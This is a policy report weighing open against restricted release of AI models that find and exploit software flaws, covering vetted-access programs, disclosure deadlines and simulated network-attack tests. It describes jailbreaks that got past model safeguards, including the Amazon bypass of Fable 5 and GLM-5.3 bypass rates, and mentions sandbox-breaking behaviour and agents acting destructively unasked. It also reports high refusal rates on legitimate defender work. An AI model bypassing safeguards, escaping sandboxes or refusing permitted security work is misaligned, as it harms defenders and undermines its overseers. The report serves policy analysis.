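# Open or restricted release of AI that can find and exploit software flaws: which better protects critical systems

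## How software flaws are found, fixed and exploited, and how AI models are released

A software vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone make a program do what its owner does not allow, such as hand over another customer's records or run a stranger's commands. An exploit is working code or a sequence of steps that uses the vulnerability. A patch is a change to the software that removes the vulnerability. Finding serious vulnerabilities in well-tested software used to take expertise that few people had, and many flaws survived for years because nobody with that expertise had looked in the right place. In 2026 AI models became able to find them too. The same model can help a bank's security team or criminals who want to rob the bank, so AI developers, security researchers and governments disagree about who should have access to it. Much of that disagreement depends on how people repair software,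 which was already slow long before AI was involved.

### One flaw, two paths

Parcel, a program invented for this example, lets organisations send each other large files. Four volunteers maintain it. Hospitals, banks and a few water companies run it on their servers, and two manufacturers have built its code into their devices. Each message sent to Parcel begins with a number stating the message's length, and Parcel sends that many characters back as a receipt. Parcel doesn't check that the number is correct. If the number is larger than the message's actual length, Parcel fills the rest of the receipt with whatever lies next to the message in the computer's memory, which might be a password.

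To fix this flaw, a defender has to find the missing check and then confirm that it matters. Many suspected flaws turn out to be harmless, so someone sets up a test copy of Parcel and shows that an outsider can reach the faulty code and get something valuable out of it. Writing the patch may take ten minutes, since it adds only one line, which compares the stated length with the true one. Testing takes longer because some old version of Parcel may have been sending wrong lengths harmlessly for years, and a patch that rejects its messages would stop a hospital's transfers. The volunteers then release the new version and wait for users to install it.

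A fix reaches users after two delays. Willis (2025), writing for Project Zero, a Google team that hunts for unknown vulnerabilities in widely used products, described the first as an "upstream patch gap", when the original supplier has a fix but the makers of products containing its code have not yet built it in. Parcel's two device manufacturers are in that position. The second delay is the patch gap proper, between the release of a fix and its installation by the user, who Willis pointed out is not protected until the fix is installed.

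An attacker has to find the flaw, build an exploit and use it. The attacker doesn't need to keep old versions of Parcel working. An exploit that fails half the time may still be good enough, and the attacker doesn't need anyone else to adopt it, since a single unpatched server is a target.

*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) models the attacker's and defender's paths as a mathematical game. In each round, a player attempts one step and succeeds with a probability that depends on the AI model the player holds. The attacker must discover the flaw and build an exploit, and can then strike in every later round. The defender must discover the flaw, then write, test and ship a patch. Once the patch ships, a fixed fraction ρ of all machines becomes protected each round. An attack *k* rounds later therefore does damage *d*(1 − ρ*k*), where *d* is the damage it would do if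 no machines were protected, and does no damage once ρ*k* reaches 1.

Suppose, using made-up numbers, that an attacker and a defender start together and every attempt succeeds half the time. Each uncertain step then takes two rounds on average, while shipping the patch takes one. The attacker has an exploit after about four rounds, and the defender ships the patch after about seven. If a tenth of the machines install it each round, the last of them is safe after about seventeen. If both sides instead have a perfect AI that never fails an attempt, the exploit arrives after two rounds, the patch after four and full protection after fourteen. The period in which an exploit exists and some machine is still exposed falls from thirteen rounds to twelve. Installation takes ten of those rounds in both cases, because the model assumes that AI does not speed it up. That assumption is disputable, but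 if it holds, faster patch-writing alone may help less than one would expect.

### Zero-days, disclosure and patch comparison

A vulnerability is a zero-day as long as the software's maker does not know about it or has no patch yet. During that time, installing updates promptly does not protect against it. Once the flaw and its patch are public, it becomes a one-day or n-day vulnerability. Administrators who install the patch are then safe from it, but those who don't are probably at greater risk than before, because more people know about the flaw.

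A researcher who finds a zero-day and wants it fixed normally follows coordinated disclosure, which means telling the maker privately and publishing after a patch or a deadline, depending on the rules. Without the pressure of a deadline, the maker may not act on the report. In an older economic model that Landolt and colleagues build on, the best deadline falls between immediate publication and indefinite secrecy, giving the maker time to write a patch while still pressing it to start. The industry settled on 90 days.

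From 2021 until November 2026, Project Zero followed a *90+30 policy*, which gave developers 90 days to patch a flaw and users 30 days to install the patch before Project Zero published the details. If Parcel's volunteers had shipped a patch 47 days after the report, Project Zero would have published the details on day 77. If they had no patch by day 90 and none on the way, Project Zero would have published anyway. For a flaw that attackers were already using, developers had seven days instead of 90.

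According to Landolt and colleagues, this arrangement protects people only if no attacker already knows the flaw, the maker patches it before somebody else discovers it independently, and it takes attackers long enough to turn the released patch into an exploit that users have time to update.

That last requirement means every patch creates a risk as well as fixing a flaw. An attacker who has never heard of Parcel's flaw can find it by comparing the old version with the new one, a technique known as diffing. The two differ by one line, which checks a message's length. Anyone who understands that line knows what the old version lacks, and the old version is still running wherever nobody has updated. In the game in *The Oracle's Gambit*, shipping the patch gives the attacker a second route, from knowing nothing to holding a working exploit in a single successful step. Diffing used to take skilled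 people days or weeks. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, now treats no delay between patch and exploit as a reasonable, if imperfect, picture of what attackers can do with AI.

Project Zero has therefore dropped the extra 30 days, which Silvanovich believed had come to offer a false sense of secrecy. It now publishes 90 days after its report whether or not a patch exists, and that deadline falls to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 in January 2028. AI developers that report flaws are also shortening their deadlines. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts its deadline from 90 days to 30 for serious vulnerabilities and 45 for the rest, starting with reports made in January 2027. Anthropic explains that models can now help write fixes, and that a bug one model can find is increasingly likely to be found by another.

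### Three things "open" can mean

People who argue about "open" AI for security may be talking about tools, about models, or about access to a service.

An open-source security tool is a program with public code. It may be a plain scanner or a harness, the software around an AI model that gives it tools, instructions, memory and checks on its results. A good harness matters a great deal. According to the newsletter *Policy Pulse* (2026), the security company Mandiant used one to find more than 100 confirmed critical vulnerabilities in two days while responding to a single incident. But a harness can't do this work without a model. If a volunteer's open-source harness uses a company's hosted model, the company can cut off access at any time, and the harness won't work again until the volunteer connects it to another model.

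An open-weight model is one whose parameters, the numbers that training produces, anyone can download. GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, is the most important example here. Users can modify such a model directly and remove its safety controls, as Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) noted of the previous version. Downloading GLM-5.3's 320 billion parameters is much easier than finding the hardware to run them. An open-weight model's training data and training code may also remain private.

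A hosted model runs on servers that its developer or a cloud company controls, and users send it requests. Access can be open in the sense that anyone may sign up, while the developer still withholds the model's most dangerous abilities. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two products as the same underlying model. Everyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards, while organisations must apply for Mythos. Pogorelec's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) explains that when someone asks Fable to write an exploit or test a system's defences by attacking it, a filter blocks the request and an older, weaker model answers.

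### The range of release choices

A developer can keep a capable model for internal use, publish it without conditions, or choose one of several options in between. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) compares four policies: controlled access, early access for selected defenders followed by public release, open weights with safeguards, and open weights with almost no safeguards. The range below adds internal use and general hosted access.

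| Release choice | Who can use the model | Can the developer monitor use? | Can the developer withdraw it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use only | The developer's own staff | Yes | Yes |
| Restricted access | People and organisations that the developer or a government has approved | Yes | Yes |
| Early-access window, then wide release | Selected defenders first, everyone later | During a hosted window; afterwards only if the model stays hosted | Same as for monitoring |
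| General hosted access with safeguards | Anyone with an account | Yes | Yes |
| Open weights with safeguards | Anyone with the hardware | No | No |
| Open weights, minimal safeguards | Anyone with the hardware | No | No |

The biggest step in the table is from hosted access to open weights. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, through which security professionals apply for Mythos, requires participants to let the company retain their data so that it can look for misuse, though some organisations are exempt. Anthropic can also narrow or end anyone's access at its own discretion if it sees violations of its policies. The lowest of the program's three tiers covers defensive work and is open to individuals who pass an identity check. The highest is for organisations that test attacks on systems such as power grids. It allows each organisation 25 users and involves the US government in every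 review. Developers cannot apply these controls to weights that people have already copied, and a developer who regrets publishing them can do little more than take down the download page.

Commey assumes that sophisticated attackers will remove the safeguards on open-weight models, but that the safeguards still deter casual misuse, while also hindering some legitimate work. How much misuse they deter depends on how hard they are to bypass. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to bypass GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. They work for Anthropic, a competitor of GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, and their tests were simulations. Still, safeguards that fail that often would not stop even an amateur for long.

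Developers also combine these choices. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks in August 2026 because of the model's hacking skill, as Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported. It used the time to test the model with vetted security partners and then, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, released the weights under the permissive MIT licence. Anthropic lets business customers outside its verification program use Mythos through a product that scans their code for vulnerabilities and tracks the fixes, but doesn't give them unrestricted access to the model.

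Commey lists disadvantages of provider control as well as advantages. The provider may see users' prompts, and a security team's prompts can list its own weak points. Price and eligibility rules exclude some people, and those who get access depend on one company.

### What AI can do in December 2026, and three positions on release

AI models now find unknown vulnerabilities in heavily tested software and write working exploits for them without human help. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that an unreleased model had found thousands of zero-days, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and limited the model to selected defenders under its *Project Glasswing* (2026). The UK government's AI Security Institute, AISI, said that model and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest jumps in cyber capability since it began testing. By November the latest version, Mythos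 5.2, could rediscover 89.6% of 1,829 published vulnerabilities in Anthropic's own test, Pogorelec reports, and an engineer at Mozilla, which makes Firefox, said it had roughly doubled its predecessor's results in scanning for bugs. Anthropic's test used published flaws, so it cannot show how many unpublished ones the model would miss. Project Zero now finds several vulnerabilities a week in products that used to yield a few a year. The ability is no longer limited to the companies that first had it, since GLM-5.3, which anyone can download, builds complete exploits on its own. Models also help to write patches, but Anthropic (2026) conceded in October that finding so many vulnerabilities had not yet reduced cyber risk enough.

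Some favor restricting the strongest models to vetted defenders, arguing that safeguards cannot yet separate good uses from bad ones reliably enough for general release. Supporters of open tools and open-weight models reply that capable attackers will find a substitute anyway, while people like Parcel's four volunteers will be left waiting. A third group would give defenders the model early and everyone else later. That plan depends on the chosen defenders putting protections in place before the general release and before attackers obtain something equally capable.

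## The case for restricting the strongest models to vetted defenders

The argument for restriction starts from defenders having more work to do than attackers. Thieves who want a hospital's files need only one usable flaw in Parcel and one server that still has it, while the volunteers need to find every such flaw and then wait for the hospital to install each patch. If a developer releases a model to everyone at once, thieves can use the flaws it finds the same day, but the hospital may not benefit for weeks. Giving the volunteers the model first lets them do some of their work before thieves get the model.

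An attacker has to combine several flaws to break into a well-defended program. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes an example from V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs websites' code. One vulnerability let an attacker read and overwrite memory, but breaking out of V8's protective enclosure generally takes a second vulnerability. OpenAI's model found both. An extra layer of protection is worth less against an attacker whose model can look for a way through each layer.

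Filtering requests doesn't remove the need for vetting, because a volunteer and a thief could use identical words to ask for a flaw in Parcel and a demonstration that it works. When Anthropic explained its filters for Fable 5, the public version of its strongest model at the time, it sorted security requests into four groups. It blocks ransomware and sabotage of power or water supplies for everybody, because attackers gain far more from them than defenders do. It means to allow routine work such as fixing known flaws, and it allows many requests that lean towards defence, such as looking for vulnerabilities that other models could find anyway. The hard group contains exploit development and penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission). Security professionals do both every day, and only their identity and authority separate their work from a crime. A filter can't check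 either, so Fable blocks the whole group.

Refusals greatly hinder defenders. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) mentions that many of them were meeting high refusal rates across the leading models. OpenAI measured the effect with a set of advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or combining several exploits. Its general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, completed 1.5% of them, while GPT-5.6-Cyber, which it trained for vetted professionals, completed 95%. A developer can use an identity check and a company's records to distinguish a penetration tester from a thief when the prompt alone is not enough, and then give GPT-5.6-Cyber only to the tester.

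The last argument for restriction is that a developer can correct mistakes more easily when it hosts the model. It can close the account of a customer who misuses the model or loosen rules that prove too tight, but it can't recall published weights. This is probably the hardest part of the case to answer, though it is a much stronger argument against open weights than against a hosted model with filters.

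Restriction also leaves flaws unfound in the software of people outside the program. Supporters accept this drawback for a limited time. Anthropic predicted in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that many other companies would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months and might release them without safeguards against misuse. On that view, restriction gives the chosen defenders a head start of months, and its value depends on how they use that time.

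### Project Glasswing

On April 7, 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to eleven partners. Nine were technology companies: Microsoft, Google, Apple, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, Broadcom, Cisco, and the security firms Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike. The other two were the bank JPMorganChase and the nonprofit Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software received the model to scan their own code and open-source code. Anthropic chose partners whose systems make up a large share of what everyone else runs, so a hospital without access to the model still benefits when Microsoft or the Linux developers fix a flaw, provided it installs the update.

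Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits. Once those ran out, partners would pay $25 per million tokens (fragments of words) sent to the model and $125 per million it produced. Anthropic also donated $2.5 million through the Linux Foundation to two open-source security projects, Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF, and $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation. In return, partners would share what they learned as far as they could. Anthropic promised a public report within 90 days.

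One of the model's early finds was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting. Another was a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, which many programs use to handle video. Automated testing tools had run the faulty line five million times without detecting the flaw. In the Linux kernel, the core of the software on most of the world's servers, the model combined several vulnerabilities to turn an ordinary user's access into full control. Developers had patched all of these before Anthropic described them. For many unpatched flaws, Anthropic published only a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of the details that lets it prove later what it knew without revealing them now.

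On June 2 Anthropic added about 150 organisations to Project Glasswing. They are based in more than 15 countries, and many work in power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access. A successful attack on any of these organisations' code could be catastrophic, and Anthropic estimated that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, also received access.

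By then the first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity, an average of about 200 each. Mythos Preview also found 271 in the Firefox browser, according to LeoDex's *Anthropic launches Claude Mythos 5 for cybersecurity, Fable 5 for public*. People have searched Firefox for flaws for decades, so few of those 271 can have been easy to find. But these figures count flaws found, and Anthropic said that the bottleneck had moved to confirming, reporting and patching them. They also measure the benefit of giving defenders the model, which a general release would have done too. The added benefit of restriction was that attackers didn't have the model at the same time, which matters little if they had something nearly as good.

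### The 32-step test

AISI built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. It has about 20 machines in four separate parts, according to The Decoder. The model starts without a login. In 32 steps, it has to find vulnerabilities, steal credentials, move between machines and reach a protected database. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours.

The AI Security Institute's (AISI) *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete its simulated attack on a network. It finished in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Nobody was defending the network, and the model wasn't penalized for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks on its own once it was inside, and said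 it couldn't tell how the model would do against a well-defended one. However, many clinics and town councils probably have weakly defended networks.

About three weeks after Glasswing's launch, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had finished the same test in 2 of 10 attempts. With so few attempts, a difference of one is not enough to rank the two models. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) concluded that the defenders' promised head start was shrinking faster than expected. In later results from AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, a newer version of Mythos Preview finished the test in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3. The newer Mythos was also the first model to finish a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which centres on industrial control systems. It did so in 3 of 10 attempts.

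The danger was real, but Anthropic's model was no longer its only source. OpenAI had released GPT-5.5 for general use with filters, and kept a more permissive version for people it had approved. A rival's model weakens the case for restriction only slightly as long as the rival also limits exploit-writing through filters or vetting. An open-weight model of the same strength would weaken it far more, because nobody could control who used it or how.

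### Who can use what in December 2026

OpenAI began vetting defenders before Anthropic did. SQ Magazine reported that its program, Trusted Access for Cyber, started in February 2026 with GPT-5.3-Codex and $10 million in credits. The program included identity checks for individuals, companies and researchers. In May OpenAI made it part of Daybreak, a suite of security products that CyberScoop described as a more open but still gated alternative to Anthropic's approach. OpenAI argued that defenders everywhere needed access before attackers found the same flaws. In August it sorted approved users into two tiers, Daybreak Blue for most defensive work and Daybreak Red for vulnerability research, exploit testing and authorised attacks.

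In August, OpenAI also entirely held back its next model, Astra, which had reached critical hacking ability in safety tests, according to Axios. OpenAI later released Astra and its successors with standard safeguards.

Anthropic moved closer to OpenAI's approach on October 6, when it opened its Cyber Verification Program to applications for Mythos and began moving Glasswing's members into the top tier. The table combines the current terms Anthropic and OpenAI publish.

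| Access | Who can get it | Newest models with fewer refusals | Intended security work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, general | Anyone, using Fable 5.2 | None | Reviewing code, patching known flaws, sorting alerts |
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Mythos 5.2 | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming vulnerabilities |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users | Mythos 5.2 | Authorised penetration testing, exploit development |
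| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users, after a review with the US government | Mythos 5.2 | Attack tests on critical systems such as power grids and interbank transfers |
| OpenAI, general | Anyone with access to the model | None | Reviewing code, patching, planning for threats |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | Sorting vulnerabilities, malware analysis, incident response, checking patches |
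| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol; GPT-6 Cyber with a separate approval | Advanced security assessments, controlled vulnerability research |

Anthropic and OpenAI treat a lone applicant, such as a Parcel volunteer, differently. Anthropic would let the volunteer use its newest model to confirm a vulnerability, and aims to answer within two days. OpenAI would approve the volunteer for Blue, but GPT-6.2 now keeps its standard safeguards unless the user belongs to an organisation with Red. In August, Blue still removed the filters from GPT-5.6 Sol, one of OpenAI's leading models at the time. Even then, completion of advanced requests rose only from 1.5% to 2%, because the model had also been trained to refuse them.

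Approval comes with conditions. Anthropic forbids mass destruction of data, denial-of-service attacks (flooding a service until it fails), physical damage, extortion and election interference in every tier. Organisations that want Red Team Access must confirm that they run background checks, control the devices their testers use and limit outgoing network connections. From December 15, even Defense Access requires a login method that resists phishing, and users can no longer connect their programs with API keys, which a thief could copy and use like passwords. OpenAI already requires individuals in Daybreak to use a hardware security key. In any vetted program, a criminal who can't pass the checks may steal the account of someone who has, and these rules address that risk.

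Restrictions also address the danger of unintended harm. OpenAI warns that models with reduced safeguards carry added risk from misalignment as well as misuse. An agent started by a well-meaning, vetted user may still do something destructive that nobody asked for. OpenAI advises defenders to run such agents in isolated environments, without access to important systems or the open internet, and to review what the agents do.

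Both programs cover an organisation's own systems by default. A security company that wants to use Mythos for its clients needs separate approval from Anthropic, and OpenAI sends such companies to a partner program.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the US government showed that governments as well as developers can restrict a hosted model. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. In the preceding weeks, the government, AISI and several private testers had spent thousands of hours in total trying to get around Fable's safeguards. None had found a universal jailbreak, a technique that unblocks a wide range of dangerous behaviour.

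At 5:21 pm on June 12, the government used export controls to order Anthropic to block every foreign national from using both models, whether inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The letter contained no details of the security concern. Anthropic explained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that it could not reliably check users' nationality on the spot, so it cut off everyone's access to both models while keeping its other models available.

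The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had got past Fable's safeguards with prompts that led it to identify several vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried, even its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. The company nevertheless trained a new filter that blocked the technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocked harmless coding requests more often.

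The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the old and the new safeguards. According to Anthropic, the Center's researchers agreed that both sets were extraordinarily strong. If so, Fable was already well protected when the government intervened.

On June 26 the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of US organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Foreign members of Glasswing waited longer for Mythos 5 while Anthropic negotiated their access with the government.

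The episode confirms that a developer can withdraw a hosted model within hours, which supporters consider a main advantage of restriction. But the withdrawal also cut off defenders. A foreign Glasswing partner that had moved its scanning to Mythos 5 lost access that evening because of a weakness in the filters on a different product, Fable. Someone defending a water company might reasonably prefer a slightly weaker model that no government can switch off.

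The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* called the directive an escalation in the use of export controls on AI and advised companies to consider whether they needed ways to check users' nationality. Anthropic accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent process set out in law. It argued that a general standard of recalling models over one narrow bypass would essentially stop all new releases by leading developers. After the controls ended, it promised the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, quick warning of serious bypasses, and computing power for joint research, so the government now also has more chances to influence a model before its release.

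The dispute had been harder to settle because developers and officials had no common way to rate how serious a bypass is. Anthropic drafted the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. It runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Assessors score how far a bypass takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily it can be turned into an attack, and how easily it can be discovered. They add the scores to get a level, which they may raise if the danger seems greater than the total suggests, but may never lower. Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. A bypass that gives attackers nothing beyond existing tools is rated CJS-0 without further scoring.

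Anthropic illustrates that last rule with Log4Shell, a vulnerability that became public in December 2021. A bypass that got a model to find Log4Shell just before then would have been serious, because nothing else could find it. The same bypass would rate CJS-0 today, because every scanner detects the flaw.

By the same reasoning, the Amazon bypass would probably rate CJS-0. Anthropic drafted the scale right after a dispute in which it had argued the same thing, so the rating would hardly be independent support. The rule is sensible, but it is awkward for those who favor restriction. Each time someone releases another capable model without safeguards, attackers gain less by bypassing Fable's filters, so the filters protect less.

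### Defenders who are left out

Anthropic wrote in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced security tools. Glasswing then had about 200 members, at most one in a thousand of those. Fixes to shared software like Linux eventually reach everyone else, but they don't protect a program that a local contractor wrote for a town council in 2009, which Glasswing members are unlikely to scan.

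One reply is to give small organisations the model's results without access to the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* says that direct access poses the greatest risk because a malicious user can try to steer the model, and that someone who can receive only a patch or a security alert has much less opportunity to do so. This seems the best answer available for Parcel, whose volunteers mostly want a correct patch and may have no use for an exploit-writing assistant. They still have to test whatever they receive.

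The companies also subsidise access for defenders. Anthropic's Defender Advantage Fund provides $35 million in credits for open-source developers, according to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026). OpenAI's *Daybreak* page offers $1 billion in subsidised access over six months to community banks, local governments, infrastructure operators, nonprofits and open-source maintainers, though registering interest doesn't guarantee a place. Patch the Planet, a separate OpenAI project with the security company Trail of Bits, supplies human experts to 41 open-source projects to check the model's findings before they reach maintainers. That help may matter more than credits, because a maintainer with two free evenings a week gains little from a model that produces 50 more reports to read.

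The objection is therefore weaker than it was in April, when independent researchers had few ways to get access. It still applies to people who don't know the programs exist, can't prove their identity to a foreign company, or need the newest OpenAI models but have no organisation to back them.

### Who chooses the defenders

Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. They had good reason to, because Glasswing's first partners included CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and Cisco, which all sell security products. A competitor outside the program had to keep up with companies using a tool it couldn't buy.

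Published criteria have since made the choice of who gets access depend less on personal judgment. Applicants can see what evidence each tier requires. An organisation that fails can reapply after seven days, and applicants waiting for a higher tier can use a lower one if they qualify for it. OpenAI says that a purchase or contract doesn't guarantee approval.

Much still depends on judgement. Anthropic considers an applicant's legal environment, including the risk that someone could force the applicant to hand over access, and is more cautious about companies that mainly serve military, intelligence or law-enforcement customers. These concerns are sensible, but they can count against an honest company because of the country it is in. A European grid operator that wants Specialized Access to test its own systems needs approval from an American company after a review that involves the American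 government. Anthropic says that most infrastructure operators need only Defense Access, which reduces the problem but does not remove it.

Supporters can answer that someone has to choose who gets access, because a developer that serves everybody also serves attackers. That justifies vetting users, but it doesn't mean the company selling the model should do it. In April, Anthropic suggested that an independent body drawing on companies and governments might be better suited to run large projects of this kind in the long term. In December, it and OpenAI were still approving their own applicants.

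### Cost and computing capacity

Restriction may also suit a developer for reasons unrelated to safety. Large models are expensive to run, and a company short of computing capacity could limit its customers and describe the limit as caution. It was reasonable to suspect this of Anthropic in April, given what Mythos Preview cost. Anthropic was giving away up to $100 million in usage credits, which would be odd if it were short of capacity. But a few dozen partners use far less than the public would, so the credits don't rule out a shortage.

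Limited computing capacity now explains much less of the restriction. Mythos 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, about a third of the April price. Anthropic charges the same for Fable 5.2, which anyone can use. It also treats the two models alike when it rations computing. Subscribers to its more expensive individual plans can use up to half of their weekly allowance on Fable and Mythos combined. Those approved for Mythos get fewer refusals but no extra computing.

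## The case for open tools and open-weight models

Anthropic's and OpenAI's programs help only defenders who apply. To use Mythos, one of Parcel's volunteers has to hear about it, prove their identity to a foreign company and let that company keep their data, and a government could still close the service at short notice. Supporters of open tools and open-weight models expect most of the world's defenders to drop out during this process. Anyone can download an open-weight model without applying, and anyone with the hardware can run it on private code for as long as they like.

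Jaya Baloo, head of operations and security at Aisle, made this case in the Help Net Security interview *Who pays when you gate cyber-capable AI models?* She expects access rules to slow defenders more than attackers, because defenders are short of time, people and tools, while attackers rarely wait for budget or procurement approval. She believes export controls on encryption had the same effect in the 1990s. Aisle sells an AI system that finds and fixes vulnerabilities, so it benefits when customers decide to do without Mythos.

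According to Commey, determined attackers can also get a capable model by stealing the weights, training a copy on a hosted model's answers, buying access through an intermediary, or waiting for a competitor or a foreign company to release something similar. Of these options, Parcel's volunteers could realistically only wait for a similar release.

Tom Uren, who writes a newsletter on cybersecurity policy, called keeping dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (2026). He expects that everyone will eventually have a model as strong as Mythos 5 on their own computer. He wants governments to spend less effort on guardrails and export bans and more on securing their own and private companies' systems. R Street, a think tank that favors free markets, objects to restricted access because whoever grants it will tend to choose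 large, well-known firms. It would let the market decide instead.

Supporters of openness don't all want the same thing. R Street mainly wants companies to sell their best hosted models to everyone, which wouldn't help defenders who can't send their code to an outside service. Baloo would use hosted and open-weight models together. Uren mostly predicts that restriction will fail, and someone could agree while regretting that failure.

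The need to keep code private is the best reason to want open weights in particular. A company's source code may contain trade secrets and its logs may contain passwords, and its contracts may forbid sending either to a model provider. Aisle's founder, Fort, explains in *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE* that the company's system can run on a customer's own hardware with no outside connection, where no provider can switch it off. Three weeks before the US government's June directive, Fort warned NATO officials that a single directive could cut off anyone relying on one American company for cyberdefence.

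### Does the ability lie in the model or the system?

These arguments depend largely on open-weight models being capable enough for the work. Supporters argue that the model is only one part of a system that finds vulnerabilities. Finding Parcel's missing check requires choosing which files to read, starting a test copy of Parcel, sending it messages, watching for leaked memory and throwing out false alarms. A harness does much of this. Aspen Digital's *Beyond model restrictions* quotes the security specialist Andy Gill, who compared choosing a good model and ignoring the harness to "buying a race engine and fitting it to a shopping trolley".

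*AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* describes tests that Fort ran soon after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. He tested eight cheap models, most of them open-weight, on vulnerabilities that Anthropic had used to showcase Mythos, giving each model the faulty function and some context. All eight found the flaw in FreeBSD, an operating system, including the smallest, which used 3.6 billion parameters at a time and cost 11 cents per million tokens. A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD was harder: one model fully explained it, while another labeled the code secure.

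A reader then found that one of the models still reported a vulnerability in FreeBSD after the patch. Fort ran six models three times each on the patched function. Only one correctly identified the code as safe every time, and three raised a false alarm every time. A defender learns little from a model that reports a flaw whether or not one exists, so the eight-out-of-eight result is weaker than it looks. Fort had also given the models the right function, so they didn't have to search for it. He acknowledged that they would do worse starting from a whole program, but argued that a good harness would narrow the search in the same way.

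In *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*, Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026) tried to measure directly how much the harness contributes. They planted nine vulnerabilities in a C program of about 550 lines. They then built a system around several copies of a model with 1.2 billion parameters, less than a two-hundredth of GLM-5.3's size. The system's other parts were conventional: a search for suspicious patterns in the code, a set of handmade test inputs, and AddressSanitizer, which reports memory errors while a program runs. The full system found all nine vulnerabilities in about four minutes on a laptop.

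They then removed the handmade parts. The model could not trigger any of the nine flaws, so it scored 0 of 9 when they required a crash as proof. When they gave credit for just pointing to the faulty line, it scored 2 of 9 and named the correct type of flaw for only one of those.

These results don't show that a tiny model in a good harness can replace Mythos. The handmade inputs and pattern search accounted for seven of the nine discoveries, and the one credited to the model duplicated something another part of the system had already found. Riegler and colleagues had also improved the system over five versions against the same nine flaws, and an early version got a perfect score by reading the answers in the program's comments. Real software is far larger, and nobody knows in advance where its flaws are or how many it has.

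Riegler and colleagues accept these limits. They claim only that the harness accounts for the gap between 9 and 0, and that anyone who credits the whole result to the model is measuring the wrong thing. They didn't try a larger model, so they can't say how well one would do without the harness. They consider restriction necessary but not sufficient, and concede that withholding a model is a rational precaution if its developer can't predict what it will be able to do with other people's harnesses.

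AgentFlow, a system that Riegler and colleagues describe, is better evidence for open weights because it found flaws that nobody had planted. It proposes changes to the harness and tests them automatically. Using an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters active at a time, it found ten zero-days in a production web browser. The browser's maker confirmed all ten, and two were critical flaws that let an attacker escape the sandbox, the enclosure meant to contain malicious code.

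The search ran on 192 graphics processors (GPUs) for seven days, or about 32,000 GPU-hours. At an assumed $2 per GPU-hour, that would cost about $65,000. A browser company or a government hacking unit could easily afford this, but four volunteers could not. AgentFlow therefore shows that open-weight models can be enough for very hard targets, but not that they are enough for defenders without money. It also does not show how many flaws Mythos would have found with the same computers.

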